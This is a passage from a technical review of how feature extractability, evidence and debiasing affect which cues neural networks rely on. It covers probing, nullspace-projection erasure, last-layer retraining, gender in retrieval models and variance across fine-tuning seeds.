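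Other measurements also depend on when researchers take them. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines models that change their answer when the prompt hints at another option. When the researchers picked the component that attended most to the hint in each version of a model, its attention correlated with this behaviour at 0.96. When they picked the component once, in the pretrained model, and followed it through later training, the correlation was −0.47. The study measures attention rather than extractability, but it shows that a component chosen before fine-tuning can be misleading.

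### Features that the label needs

Debiasing may make a bias easier to extract because the correct rule also uses the biased feature. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two properties of a feature. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label. The word "not" is often necessary for one sentence to contradict another but seldom sufficient. Two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence are neither necessary nor sufficient.

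Joshi and colleagues tested whether a feature is easier to extract when the task requires it. They used sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the competing feature. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two numbers were equal. In the other, a 2 reversed that label, so the network had to detect the 2. They then varied how strongly the 2 correlated with the label. As the correlation weakened, the 2 became harder to extract in the first task, but it remained easy to extract in the second, even without any correlation.

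They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI after adding exclamation marks that usually went with one label. Word overlap, which they consider necessary for entailment, was slightly easier to extract after each of the three debiasing methods, with compression rising from 3.5 to between 3.6 and 4.2. Compression for the exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2 when the researchers balanced the training data, but only to 42.9 with product of experts, and it rose slightly to 48.5 with debiased focal loss. Necessity may therefore explain why overlap remains extractable, but it does not fully predict what debiasing does to an irrelevant feature.

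This also helps explain why Hermann and Lampinen found the reverse of the debiasing result. They trained networks to name an object's shape, texture or colour when the three varied independently, and the two irrelevant features generally became harder to decode, though they stayed above chance. A network doesn't need an object's colour to name its shape, whereas it can hardly compare the meanings of two sentences without representing which words they share.

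Word overlap is therefore not strictly a competing feature under the two-feature model, where the target alone determines the label. If a network must combine overlap with word order, learning the target can make overlap more extractable.

### Changing only the last layer

A network can also encode the target clearly without using it in the last layer, which turns the internal representation into an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) showed this in image networks that relied on the background. The target was decodable from the frozen representation, and retraining only the last layer on data that broke the link between object and background made the networks rely on the object. The failure was therefore in how the last layer weighted the features that earlier layers had learned.

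In a similar experiment, Park and colleagues froze seven image representations, including raw pixels and several pretrained networks, and trained only a classifier on top. When texture matched the object only at chance during training, the classifiers named the object in 57% of images where the two conflicted and followed the texture in 5%. When texture always matched during training, they named the object in 11% and followed the texture in 86%. The representations were identical in both cases, so the object was just as decodable when the classifiers mostly followed the texture.

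When texture matched the label 75% of the time, the classifiers chose the object more often (45%) than the texture (29%). They preferred texture only when it matched more often than that. Extractability from a frozen representation therefore cannot by itself determine which cue they choose, which agrees with Lovering and colleagues' claim that evidence also matters. When texture always matched, both cues predicted every label, so the strong preference for texture suggests that it was easier to extract.

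### Erasing a feature

To find out whether a finished network uses a feature, researchers can remove it from the representation and see whether the answers change. A common method, iterative nullspace projection, starts with a linear probe for the feature. The probe's weights *w* define a direction in the representation, and multiplying every vector by

$$P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{\|w\|^2}$$

removes whatever lies along that direction. If the probe reads only the first coordinate, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The researchers then train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe can read the feature.

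Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model and found that removing a property could do little harm even when it was easy to probe. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites this work to support the point that decodability does not imply use. But some probes do find features that a model uses. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for whether a verb's subject is singular or plural to adjust a language model's internal vectors, which improved the model's verb agreement in sentences designed to test it.

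In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read three things from networks trained on nested brackets: how deep the nesting was, how far apart brackets were in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Erasing the directions that encoded depth or distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next ruined it. The two interventions differ, so the size of the contrast may partly reflect the method.

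*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for truthfulness in a Google language model into smaller features and switched off equally large groups of them. Switching off features that influenced both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that influenced only the probe and 1% for random features.

A weak probe result doesn't prove that information is unused, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) took image networks that count objects and replaced parts of one image's representation with those of another. Replacing some parts in the middle layers changed the network's count, even though probes could barely read a count from them. Probes could read the count clearly from parts of the last layer, but replacing those parts no longer affected the answer.

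Erasure can also remove too much. When Joshi and colleagues erased word overlap from RoBERTa, accuracy fell sharply on overlapping pairs that were not entailments. If the model had used overlap only as a shortcut, erasing it should have raised accuracy on these pairs. The procedure probably also removed more complex features that contain overlap. Erasing exclamation marks had no significant effect on accuracy.

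Even a perfect erasure would show only what the finished network uses, not whether it adopted the feature because the feature was easy to extract. To test that, researchers would have to change the feature's extractability before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning might restore what they had removed if all the weights could change.

### Gender in a retrieval model

In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) combined description lengths with erasure in document-search models, which turn a query and each document into vectors and rank the documents by how well their vectors match the query's. They trained 25 models, each starting from a separately pretrained BERT, and analysed 24 after excluding one outlier. They measured how easily a probe could extract a person's gender and occupation from the models' vectors for biographies.

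Both features were more extractable than in the original BERT models, but neither feature's extractability correlated with performance on two widely used sets of search queries. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore selected queries that specify a gender, such as one asking for a country's first female prime minister. Models with more extractable gender did better on these queries, but not on queries about people that don't mention gender.

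Erasing gender confirmed that the models used it. Performance fell by five points on the gendered queries and stayed the same on the neutral ones. So extractability was related to performance only where the task required the feature, and averaging over all queries hid this relationship.

The models also did better on queries about one gender than the other. Erasure left this gap unchanged, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that the bias came from the queries or documents, not from gender information in the representation. They cite earlier work in which gender extractability did predict bias in classification tasks, so the result may not hold outside retrieval.

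In the retrieval models, gender was much easier to extract than occupation, but the gap was narrower than in the original BERT models. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues inferred from Lovering and colleagues' work that the retrieval models should be less likely to use gender as a shortcut for occupation. They did not test this with conflicting cues.

### One starting point, different outcomes

Fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times can produce models that score similarly on the ordinary test set but vary widely in how they generalise, as McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The runs differ only in random choices, such as the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the new output layer.

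A description length measured on the pretrained model is the same for every run, so it cannot explain these differences between runs, which can be large. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiment, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average accuracy of 38.9% on examples where overlap misleads, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points over five seeds. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about a third of such models would score below 20% or above 58%.

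Extractability after fine-tuning may not explain the differences either. The compression of word overlap in those five models averaged 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so models that behaved very differently encoded overlap about equally well. The target feature's extractability might have varied more, but nobody measured it in those models.

One possible explanation is that random choices matter most when extractability and evidence are nearly balanced. A model far from its switching point would then adopt the same feature in every run, while one close to it could adopt either. Mendelson and Belinkov's results fit this loosely. On HANS items where the second sentence is a continuous part of the first, ordinary models averaged 6.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. But accuracy cannot fall below zero, which limits the spread at such low averages. A better test would be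 to fine-tune many models at each counter-evidence rate and check whether the variation peaks near the switching point.

The 24 retrieval models also varied in performance, though they had different starting points as well. One model was the best on one dataset and the worst on another. Gender and occupation were about equally extractable from all of them, so differences in the extractability of these two features can explain little of the variation in overall performance.

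### More than two competing features

Lovering and colleagues assume one competing feature but acknowledge that real data may contain more. Some of their competing features are themselves combinations of features, such as one that is present if a sentence contains either "no" or "not". A network could learn to ignore one of these words while still relying on the other, and a single description length for the pair would not show this.

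If each feature has one description length, and a network always prefers the feature with the shorter description when the evidence is equal, then its preferences must form a consistent ranking. A network that prefers colour to shape and shape to texture must also prefer colour to texture. Hermann and Lampinen found the first two preferences in ambiguous training sets, but they did not pair colour with texture or make all three features predict the label at once.

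When Scimeca and colleagues let four cues compete, their networks mostly used colour, and when colour was unavailable, they used size. Counter-examples to one competing feature may therefore only make the network use the next easiest one. An example that has every competing feature but lacks the target feature is a counter-example to all of them, though researchers must know what those features are to construct it.

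Several weak features can also compete as a group. In Paren's experiment, networks failed to learn a perfect but harder feature alongside five weak ones. A majority vote of the five saves only 0.1 bit per label compared with guessing, and the perfect feature would save another 0.9 bits. Under the compression account of Marty and colleagues, the weak features should therefore increase the data needed to adopt the perfect one by at most about a tenth. Something else must have caused the failure, such as the longer inputs or the fact that the networks memorised nearly all the training examples, which left few errors for the perfect feature to correct.
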